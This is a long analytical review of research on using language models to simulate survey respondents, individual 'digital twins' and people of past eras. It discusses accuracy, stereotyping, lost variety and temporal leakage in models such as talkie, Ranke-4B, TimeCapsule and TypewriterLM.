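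The concern that demographic prompts treat group differences as innate is a good reason not to use them for brainstorming. It is less persuasive for surveys, because a researcher who wants to know whether Black women answer differently from other people has to identify them somehow, and comparing groups does not imply that their differences are innate. The concern is stronger when a simulation exaggerates the differences and nobody compares it with real people.

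### Ratings of fifty groups

Researchers also use models to simulate how people judge a group, rather than to simulate the group's members. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White heterosexual men who are not transgender more positively. People may hide their prejudices from researchers, so the study shows that the models differ from what people say about these groups, but not necessarily from what they think.

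The average Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the distance between people's own ratings of different traits. Khan and colleagues also introduced the Fidelity Parity Ratio, which compares how faithfully a model simulates different groups. They used a threshold of four fifths, a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines. Under that rule, hiring from one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of discrimination. For example, if a simulation had a fidelity of 0.6 for disabled people and 0.8 for everyone else, its ratio would be 0.75, below the threshold. All five models fell below the threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

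A ratio like this measures only whether groups are simulated equally well, so a simulation with a fidelity of 0.3 for every group would score a perfect 1. The result can also depend on how the researcher turns distances into fidelity scores. If the distances for two groups are 0.1 and 0.2, their ratio is 0.5. But subtracting each distance from 1 gives fidelity scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and their ratio of 0.89 is above the threshold.

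### Where the distortions come from

Wang and colleagues attribute the outsider effect to how people write. A blind person who writes about cooking has little reason to mention being blind, so the words "a blind person" often appear in text by sighted people. White people also rarely mention that they are White. This explanation fits the groups that showed the strongest effects, but Wang and colleagues did not trace any answer to the training text.

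They tested the explanation indirectly with names. Text about a group often comes from outsiders, but an author's name usually appears next to their own writing. Replacing "a Black woman" with a name such as Ebony Washington generally moved the answers closer to those of real Black women, as the explanation predicts. Names also helped for Black men on most models, but helped less for White men and women.

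Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the training objective, which they argue rewards a model for producing likely text and so discourages less common answers. This is only partly right, because the usual objective also penalises a model for assigning too high a probability to the common answer. Suppose 70% of women would answer yes to a question and 30% would answer no. A model that assigns the answers those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that assigns yes a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.39. Learning to predict text therefore favours the correct spread of answers. The spread can still be wrong if the model doesn't correctly infer what kind of person is writing, if software always selects the most likely answer, or if later tuning narrows the output. Wang and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results cannot separate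 these causes.

A model may also have learned how groups differ without using this knowledge in its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared the internal representations of groups in Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the groups' answers to Pew surveys. Groups that answered similarly tended to have similar representations, with correlations of up to about 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. A simple statistical model based on one small component of Mistral-7B came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than Mistral-7B's own answers did, but it did not predict how the groups ranked on individual questions. The match was also weak for combinations of race and religion.

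The best evidence on tuning comes from *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), which compared the base and tuned versions of six open models. In one experiment, each prompt described a person who liked, disliked or had no feelings about a group, and the model completed that person's opinion of the group. GPT-4o classified the completions, and it agreed with human coders nearly as well as the coders agreed with one another.

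Given the same unfinished sentence, tuned models added moral commentary about 40% of the time and spoke as an AI assistant in about two thirds of their answers. Base models did each about 1% of the time or less. Telling the tuned models not to do this reduced the assistant remarks to almost a quarter. Even then, only 9% of their answers contained anything negative about the group, compared with about a third for base models. A third of the prompts explicitly described a person who disliked the group, so the tuned models often failed to play the person they were given.

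The second experiment compared the models with 1,322 survey participants who had each chosen four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Base models were more negative than the participants, and tuned models were more positive. Real people used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats, a difference that mostly disappeared in the tuned models. But tuned models followed the instructions better than base models did, and their references to social groups were closer to those of real people. It was also about as easy to tell the supposed writer's party from a tuned model's word list as from a real person's, and harder to tell from a base model's. Lyman and colleagues concluded that neither type of model is always better.

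Tuning therefore explains much of the missing hostility, but not every distortion. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. The base models already dropped race and religion too often, and tuning made little difference.

### Richer personas, worse opinions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested the effect of having a model add detail to personas, which a researcher might try when simulated people seem too alike. They used about a million personas and six open models. The simplest personas contained only census facts, such as age, sex, race and state. For others, a model added measurable details like income and occupation, then subjective ones like political affiliation and hobbies. The richest personas were free descriptions that a model wrote from the census facts.

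Simulated votes moved further from the real ones as models wrote more of each persona. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, personas with only census facts came closest to the result, while those with descriptions the model wrote freely voted Democratic in every state. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 shifted in the same direction, although the models had probably seen those results in training. Personas with more model-written detail also preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one and *La La Land* to *Transformers*, but Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these choices.

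The persona descriptions became more positive as they grew longer. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely missing. A model can also introduce an error before the simulated election begins by inventing a person's politics, because a persona described as a Democrat will vote like one.

### Attempts to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. At a temperature of 1.4, its answers contained as many unusual words as people's, but only because they were partly gibberish, and they still varied less in meaning than people's.

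Names also cannot indicate that someone is blind or non-binary, though these were among the groups that models misrepresented most consistently. Names can also introduce stereotypes, so they are not necessarily more neutral than labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that when models rated the writers of texts, Black and Arab names prompted negative judgements of character, and all four minority groups tested received lower marks for self-discipline.

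Life stories might help a model combine several identities, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not test this. They found that telling models to consider both identities, or to reason step by step, made no useful difference. Li and colleagues' results suggest that life stories invented by a model are likely to make the simulations worse. Real life stories add information, but Pew's digital twins, which used real people's earlier answers, still exaggerated differences between groups.

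Another remedy is audience segmentation, a marketing method that sorts people by traits relevant to the topic. In *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, Qin, Li and Cheng (2026) tried six sets of traits on two open models and compared the results with 594 Americans' feelings about climate change. The table gives averages for the two models. The spread within groups is a standard deviation on a seven-point scale, and the difference between groups is a Wasserstein distance adjusted for the length of the scale.

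| Traits in the prompt | Spread within groups | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 demographic traits | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 15 traits chosen from theory | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Demographics and 59 traits from theory | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 15 traits chosen by an algorithm | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Answers to 15 climate questions | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Answers to 4 climate questions | 0.74 | 0.15 |

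Given only demographics, one of the models gave almost identical answers for everyone in a group. Fifteen well-chosen traits generally worked better than 59. The algorithm's traits seem to reproduce the differences between groups almost perfectly only because the result averages two models, one too low at 0.11 and the other too high at 0.25. The climate questions helped partly because they closely resemble what the model had to predict. All the better versions also require researchers to survey people about relevant attitudes first, which removes some of the savings that make simulation attractive.

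### Measured harms and useful pilots

These experiments measure errors such as lost variety, an outsider's tone, and lower fidelity for some groups. The claim that these errors wrong people needs a separate argument, which Wang and colleagues base on history. For example, parents and carers have often spoken for autistic people, and sought medical treatment when autistic people wanted acceptance and practical adjustments. Khan and colleagues similarly warn of epistemic injustice, which here means misrepresenting a group as a source of knowledge, but they measured differences in ratings and fidelity, not harm to people.

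In experiments by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), participants felt more harmed by image search mistakes that reinforced gender stereotypes than by other mistakes. Simulated survey answers might affect people who read them in a similar way, but the more serious risk is probably that a company or government acts on the answers without asking the group concerned. That can harm members of the group even if they never see the answers.

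The risk is much smaller when a simulation only helps to prepare a study of real people. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified in pilot studies, or where the questions would distress participants. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of news headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects, but they did not reliably reproduce the size of the effects or how much they varied between groups. Knowing the direction may be enough to choose between two versions of an experiment, as in the "simulate-then-validate" approach that Hullman and colleagues describe.

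Suppose a designer tests a questionnaire on simulated blind people before giving it to real ones. If several of them misunderstand an instruction, she can easily rewrite it, and little is lost if real respondents would have understood the original. But if none of them objects to anything, she has learned very little, because a flattened group is most likely to leave out the objections that only a few people would raise.

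## Comparisons with specific living people

A simulation built from one person's record could keep the unusual opinions that group simulations lose, and a researcher can check it by asking that person the same questions. Park and colleagues published the first large test of this kind in 2024, in a paper then titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*.

An AI interviewer with a synthetic voice spoke to each of the 1,052 American participants for about two hours. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, which interviews people across the United States about their lives, and added about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, along with notes that GPT-4o had written about the participant in roles such as psychologist and demographer. GPT-4o then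 answered the General Social Survey as that person. It matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

That score made the twins look closer to the real people than they were, since giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75%. Some interview questions were also nearly identical to survey questions. For example, both asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. Park and colleagues later removed 27 such questions, and the GPT-4o simulations score 83% on the remaining 150.

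They revised the paper in late 2026 under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and repeated the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With only demographics, the model matched 60.4% of participants' survey answers, about one point more than guessing the most common answer every time would. It did no better with a paragraph that participants had written about themselves. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with participants' other survey answers, and 72.8% with both.

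The researchers estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. Outsiders can't check these estimates because the interviews are too personal to publish, although academics can apply for access to the real and simulated survey answers. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but they collected the data and did the first analyses before it existed.

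### Five hundred questions

*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents Twin-2K-500, a shared dataset for researchers. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans who completed four rounds of questions in early 2025, spending almost two and a half hours on them in total.

| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | Age, income, religion, party |
| Personality | 279 | Extraversion, empathy, anxiety, reluctance to spend money |
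| Cognitive ability | 85 | Logic puzzles, arithmetic, financial knowledge |
| Economic preferences | 34 | Patience, attitude to risk, sharing money with a stranger |
| Errors of judgement | 48 | Versions of 16 well-known experiments |
| Prices | 40 | Whether to buy a product at a given price |

The last round repeated 88 questions on errors of judgement and prices. Toubia and colleagues built twins from the participants' other answers and had them predict the answers to these questions. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers and 59.2% for random guesses. Toubia and colleagues reported this as 88% of the participants' own consistency, but the twins' improvement over guessing was only 56% as large as the participants'. This first test did not compare the twins with simulations based on demographics alone.

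The twins reproduced about half of the known effects. In one experiment where they failed, participants saw a high or a low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's estimates shifted towards that number, but it had no effect on the twins because almost 99% of them gave the correct answer, 54, which only about 10% of people knew. In another question, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protected against a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did.

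### New studies with the same people

Four of the dataset's creators and 19 other researchers then tested the twins on questions from outside the dataset. The resulting paper by Peng and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in September 2026, covers 19 studies on subjects such as misinformation, online privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part in at least one study. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, each person's full record, about 128,000 characters long, and had it complete the same questionnaires. They had registered 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not select outcomes based on how well the twins did.

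| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did. It raised the correlation to 0.197, which is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, a simulation with that correlation will put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics alone and 50% for chance.

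The twins' correlation is weak partly because people answer the same questions inconsistently. If people's answers correlated at 0.5 with their own later answers, correcting for this would raise the twins' correlation from 0.197 to about 0.28, which is still weak.

The twins were not much better at estimating averages. They missed the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of about ten people. Correlations were higher for questions about personality and conflict, and lower for questions about politics and questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins tended to give the more acceptable answer.

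### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and some of the comparisons are more convincing than others.

They call it "insufficient individuation" when twins stay too close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the model's answer without a persona and by 0.252 from the real person's answer. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

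The difference between those distances would not prove much on its own, because people's answers vary by chance and a simulation's mostly don't. Suppose a woman answers 3 half the time and 5 the other half, and the model's default is 4. A twin that answers 4 matches her average, but its answer is identical to the default and always one point away from hers. A better test is how often a twin matches the person when its answer differs from the default. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, twins given interviews and survey answers matched the person in 67% of such cases, compared with 49% for simulations based on demographics.

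The evidence for stereotyping has a similar problem. Twins with full records were only 0.132 away from simulations of the same people based on demographics, but the two should be fairly similar because the full records include the demographics. Stronger evidence is that almost 500 further answers added so little accuracy. Park and colleagues again found better results with their own records. When their twins disagreed with the demographic simulation, the twins matched the person 64% of the time, while the demographic simulation did so only about a quarter of the time.

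"Representation bias" means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, and found that accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues also found lower accuracy for the least educated and poorest participants. But these participants changed their own answers more over two weeks, so part of the gap may arise because their answers are harder to predict.

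The two studies had different results for moderates, who were among the people whom interview-based twins predicted worst in the study by Park and colleagues. The difference in scoring probably explains this. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, and a twin's prediction cannot be far off if the person answers near the middle of the scale.

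Comparing average answers across many subjects revealed a fourth distortion, which is ideological. The twins in the 19 studies expressed more trust in other people than the real participants did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They also expressed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Peng and colleagues call these leanings "pro-human" and "pro-technology". They are not a simple bias towards one party, and the simulations by Claude Opus 5.5 had almost no overall lean towards liberal or conservative answers.

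Finally, the twins were "hyper-rational": their answers showed too much knowledge and too few of the usual human mistakes. The clearest example involves the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. The twins did not show the effect in a newly designed experiment, but they showed it strongly in a version of a famous 2003 experiment that was probably described in the model's training data. Tests that reuse classic experiments can therefore make twins seem more human than they are.

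"Hyper-rational" describes the twins' behaviour less well in games with real money. In one game, a player could send money to a stranger, the researchers tripled it, and the stranger could return some. Strangers returned 47% of the tripled amount on average, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41, and a player who wanted to earn as much as possible would have sent everything. In the study by Park and colleagues, people sent 68% of their money and the twins with the fullest records sent 52%. In a second game, where contributing to a shared pot cost the contributor money, people contributed 74% and twins 56%. The twins were therefore less profit-seeking than people in the first game and more so in the second. Without a persona, the model gave 50% in both games, which suggests that the twins mostly stayed near its default.

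### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

Park and colleagues conclude that personal records make simulations substantially more accurate, while Peng and colleagues conclude that the records barely help. Peng and colleagues correctly point out that the much higher correlations in the 2024 paper were across each person's answers, whereas theirs were across people. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the revised paper also reports correlations across people, which reach 0.64 for survey questions with ordered answers. These are estimates of the correlations between underlying opinions. Such estimates tend to be somewhat higher than ordinary correlations, but that could not account for a gap between 0.64 and 0.197.

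The 2024 result is less impressive when compared with baselines, but the disagreement remains. Compared with demographics alone, personal records raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in the revised study and by only 0.2 in the 19 new ones. Partial credit shrinks such differences because even poor answers earn some, but the gain in exact matches is still large.

The remaining difference comes mainly from how closely the records resembled the test questions. Park and colleagues predicted a person's answers to a survey partly from that person's other answers to it. For example, a twin predicting whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong had that person's answer about sex between young teenagers. The interviews also covered many of the survey's subjects. By contrast, the twins in the 19 studies predicted opinions about hiring algorithms from answers to personality questionnaires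 and logic puzzles.

Results from conventional statistical models support this explanation. Peng and colleagues trained one on the same personal records, along with other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 such participants, its correlation was below 0.29, so the records seem to contain little information about those questions. Park and colleagues trained a similar model on participants' other survey answers and demographics. It matched 72.6% of survey answers, compared with 62.1% when it used only demographics. The records in Park and colleagues' study contained much more relevant information, and the language model used it about as well as the statistical model did.

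The two teams also got similar results when their tests were similar. In the games with money, which nothing in the interviews or the survey closely resembled, the interview-based twins had an average correlation across people of only 0.11, lower than the average in the 19 studies. A company that has asked its customers about many kinds of shoe might therefore predict reasonably well what they think of a new one, but its records would be a poor basis for predicting how they will vote on a new tax.

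### Extreme people and tidy opinions

Di Cursi and colleagues found that even fairly accurate digital twins can place unusual people too close to the middle of a scale. Better records reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of simulated answers to a personality questionnaire was 42% of that of the real answers when the model was given only demographics, and 82% when it was given interviews and survey answers.

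Some of this loss is unavoidable if a simulation gives its best guess for each person. Across people, the personality scores of interview-based twins correlated at 0.56 with those of their human counterparts. A statistically ideal predictor with the same correlation would place people who are two standard deviations above the mean only about 0.6 standard deviations above it on average (2 × 0.56²). Guessing closer to the mean keeps the average error low, but it makes twins a poor way to find the shyest or angriest people in a group.

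Psychologists and pollsters also need to know how answers relate to one another. The table compares these relationships for people and for two kinds of simulation in the revised study.

| | People | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 14% | 43% | 24% |
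| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Simulated people have more consistent opinions than real people do. A simulated person who takes the conservative side on one question is too likely to take it on the others, so a researcher using simulated people to study polarisation would overestimate it. Simulated people also answered different questions about the same personality trait more consistently than real people did.

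Chance variation in people's answers weakens the correlations between questions, so any simulation that leaves it out will make those correlations somewhat too strong. The conventional statistical model made them 1.45 times as strong as they really were, and the best twins made them 1.74 times as strong. Most of the excess in the best twins may therefore come from leaving out chance variation. With demographics alone, the correlations were 2.83 times as strong as they really were, and leaving out chance variation explains that excess much less well.

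### Better models and better records

Peng and colleagues' best correlation was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its output turned down. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not beat it, and neither did DeepSeek or a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour in experiments, did worse.

Developers have since released more capable models, but the revised study by Park and colleagues gives reason to doubt that capability alone will be enough. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised survey accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points, but simulations based only on demographics improved almost as much as those with full records. The newer model predicted survey answers better in general, with little sign that it used personal information better. Much of its advantage also came from answering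 more consistently. After correcting for inconsistency, the two models' correlations with people's survey answers were about the same.

Some distortions were worse with Claude Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o. Given only demographics, GPT-4o produced survey answers with 94% of the real spread, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both models also exaggerated the effects in five social science experiments. For interview-based twins, the typical effect was 3.3 times the real size with GPT-4o and 5.2 times with Claude Opus 5.5.

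Exaggerated effects can mislead a researcher who uses twins to plan a study. One of the five experiments tested whether people blame someone more for harm done on purpose. A researcher would need 94 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the real effect, but if she relied on the best twins, she would recruit only 25 and would probably miss it.

There is stronger evidence that simulations improve with better records than with better models, but adding more of the same material brings diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding a different kind of record helped more. Interviews were better for predicting facts about people's lives and survey answers were better for predicting attitudes, which is probably why the combination did best.

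Summarising or reformatting a person's record has made little difference to the results. Peng and colleagues replaced the full answers with a summary a tenth as long, which included scores such as how extraverted the person was compared with others, and the twins did about as well. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews were also nearly as good as the transcripts. Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen combinations of format, model and prompt, and accuracy ranged only from 68% to 72%. Shorter records do take less computation to process.

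Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Simulating a person's answers from the interview then cost less than a dollar, so collecting interviews makes most sense if researchers will use them many times. Existing panels, such as the German household survey that Kinzinger and Hartmann used, are a cheaper source of records, but the poor results of Pew's twins show that a history of survey answers does not guarantee good results.

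Fine-tuning can narrow the gap further. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions. It matched 75.2% of survey answers, closing about a third of the gap between the best ordinary twins and people's own consistency. But this requires real answers to every question the twins will be asked. In the games with money, the fine-tuned model also predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

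A different kind of record might help most with the games. People's choices in each game had an average correlation of 0.44 with their own choices two weeks later, so people differed in stable ways that the twins mostly missed. Park and colleagues suggest supplementing what people say about themselves with observed behaviour, such as a record of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent.

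## Models trained only on text from the past

Psychologists can't survey ancient Romans or run experiments on them, so a simulation of Romans has to rely on what they wrote. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed training models on the surviving texts of past societies, then giving the simulated people the same surveys and experiments that psychologists give to living people. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes some of their suggestions, such as comparing how Vikings, Romans and early modern Japanese people cooperate in economic games.

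Michael Varnum explained the reasoning in a Scientific American interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Psychologists who study people of the past usually rely on indirect evidence, such as divorce records or the words used in books. Models trained on modern writing had reproduced the results of many experiments on living people. In one set of 70 experiments, the simulated and real results correlated at about 0.9. These models also answer most like people in Western, English-speaking countries, whose writing dominates their training text. Varnum inferred that a model trained on another society's writing would capture some of that society's mentality.

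The weak point in this argument is that modern training text includes psychology papers, opinion polls and millions of people's comments about their own lives, which may help a model predict how an experiment will turn out. Text from the Viking Age, for example, contains no results from economic games.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection to the proposal, arguing that such models represent the surviving archive rather than simulate past minds or populations. That archive depends on who could write, which kinds of text they wrote and what later generations preserved. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, about discourse and about populations. For example, a model trained on English text up to 1900 might support the claim that books often discussed hanging in religious terms. With more evidence, it might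 help show which arguments were familiar to people who read. But it could not show that 70% of adults favoured hanging, because that figure would include people whose opinions never reached the archive.

Historians also infer thoughts from texts, so the objection does not rule out learning about past minds this way, although historians can point to the documents behind an inference. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen (2026) suggests a more modest use for these models, exploring an era's "mental furniture", meaning its assumptions, authorities and vocabulary. Mental furniture is close to what Febvre called mental tools, and exploring it stays on the middle step of the ladder.

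Varnum accepts that surviving texts come mostly from educated elites. He suggests adjusting the simulated answers using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today, and checking the results against other historical evidence, though he calls both remedies imperfect. The adjustment seems especially doubtful because it assumes that class affected Romans as it affects people today, which is one of the things a researcher would want to find out.

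### Building talkie

The cheapest way to make a historical model is to fine-tune a modern one. Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* gives the example of MonadGPT, a modern model fine-tuned on 11,000 texts from the early modern period. Such a model can still draw on what it learned before fine-tuning. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that a fine-tuned model's output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from genuine historical text. The paper tentatively concludes that a model may need to learn from period prose from the start.

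When Talkie was released in April 2026, it was the largest model trained only on text from the past that its developers knew of. It has 13 billion parameters (weights). Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then were out of copyright in the United States. They kept mainly to English because they are native speakers and wanted to check the documents themselves.

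None of this text was originally digital, so software had to transcribe it from scanned pages, and it often misreads old print. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, it turned the Emerald City into the "Emerald Cit4". To measure the effect of these errors, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same texts. With equal computing power, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old texts, which is worse for a period model than spelling errors, so the team is developing its own transcription software.

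Levine and colleagues then had to remove text from after 1930, which can be included by mistake when a library catalogue misdates a book or an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. They built a filter to discard whole documents containing short word sequences that were out of place in the period. The filter missed some later text, so Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

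Training on this text produced a base model. To avoid introducing modern language, Levine and colleagues then tuned it on questions and answers taken from old books with a regular structure, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859).

These books did not make talkie good enough at following instructions, so the developers turned to modern models. They wrote prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, had talkie answer them, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to judge the answers. They then trained talkie to give more of the kinds of answer that were preferred. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they had talkie hold conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and trained it on the better ones.

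Training with a modern judge can change how a model answers without teaching it any modern facts. After this training, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters answered in lists, like a web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that such training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use period models as judges in future. Lists are easy to notice, but if the judge also preferred answers that were more balanced or more polite about other people, a researcher might mistake that preference for the attitudes of 1930. The base model avoids this problem, so it is the safer choice for studying attitudes, although it requires more careful prompting.

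### A twin trained on the web

If talkie gives an odd answer about marriage, the cause could be the age of its training text, but a model of its size might give odd answers whatever text it was trained on. To separate these explanations, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on recent web pages. If the twin gives the same odd answer, the old text is probably not the cause.

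The twin did better than Talkie on standard tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain the rest. Both factors also complicate comparisons of attitudes. Talkie learned partly from patents and court decisions, and its twin from web pages, so a difference in their answers about marriage could reflect the kind of text as well as the period. A better comparison would add a third model, trained on modern books, newspapers and court decisions with scanning errors added on purpose.

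Comparing talkie with the twin also cannot show how tuning changed talkie, because the released models listed in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* include base and tuned versions of talkie but only a base version of the twin.

### Other models and their purposes

Three other projects made different choices about dates, text and size.

| Model | Dates of text | Parameters | Training text | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
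| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other print | Studying how models forecast, invent and generalise |
| Ranke-4B | Up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens of historical text | Studying past beliefs without hindsight |
| TimeCapsule | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words, mostly British | Interpreting Victorian ideas |
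| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 98% from Harvard library books | Open resource for research on language, history and models |

Ranke-4B comes from the History LLMs project at the University of Zurich. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern language model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 but cannot forget the war that followed. They want to extend measurements of attitudes back in time and to study how people reasoned about a future they did not know. daily.dev lists five cutoffs for their family of models, so a researcher could ask the same question of a model whose training text ends in 1929 and one whose text ends in 1933. However, the two would share nearly all their text, so a real change in opinion over those four years might barely alter the answer.

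Göttlich and colleagues also present such models as a way to put Collingwood's idea of re-enactment into practice. In re-enactment, a historian rethinks a thought to interpret evidence that somebody had it. The comparison is loose, because a period model can produce a plausible thought that nobody had.

TimeCapsule is much smaller. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) ended its training text at 1875 and wanted to see how it would handle words whose modern meaning it had never seen. When prompted about a computer, it wrote about an enlarged and diseased lung. The researchers suggest that the model linked computing with the statistics of illness and death, a reasonable association for 1875. But small models often produce irrelevant text, and the researchers supplied the chain of associations themselves. Their explanation would be more convincing if many differently worded prompts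 about computers led to medical statistics and invented words did not. They do warn that the model is "not a proxy for Victorian consciousness".

Luo and colleagues took the strictest approach to tuning. Every word of an example reply in TypewriterLM's tuning data had to appear in the historical passage the reply was based on, apart from minor variations in form and a short list of words like "the" and "thou". Software rejected any reply that broke this rule. The rule keeps out modern words like "teenager", but a reply can still express a modern thought in old words. The process also used modern models. One ranked the replies for quality, and Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand.

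Even so, TypewriterLM gave correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to an error in how they used library dates. For a journal, the catalogue may record the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date from before 1913. They fear that later social values may have entered the training data in the same way. These are much harder to detect, because a model's apparent support for racial equality, for example, might come from older abolitionist writing.

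How much a leak matters depends on what the model is used for. A single page about 1936 can ruin a test of whether talkie can forecast the 1930s. The same page would hardly affect a study of Victorian attitudes to marriage, which depends far more on whose opinions the rest of the text contains.

### Whose words the models learn from

A period model can learn a farm labourer's opinion of hanging only if he or somebody else wrote it down, a publisher printed it or a family kept the letter, and a library preserved and scanned it. If it is handwritten, somebody must also transcribe it. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) point out in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that most handwritten documents that libraries have scanned still have no transcription. The developers of Talkie mention only printed sources, so the labourer's letter would probably be missing from Talkie's training data even if it had survived.

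According to published figures, 37% of TimeCapsule's 136,302 documents are parliamentary or legal and under 2% are essays or letters. Longer documents count for more in training, so the mix of text the model learned from may differ from these shares. Words such as "he" and "his" appear five times as often as "she" and "her".

TypewriterLM's training text includes proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, in which poor people speak as defendants and witnesses. These proceedings supply 39 million tokens. Parliamentary debates supply 193 million, and Harvard's books supply almost 53 billion, about 1,350 times as many as the court proceedings.

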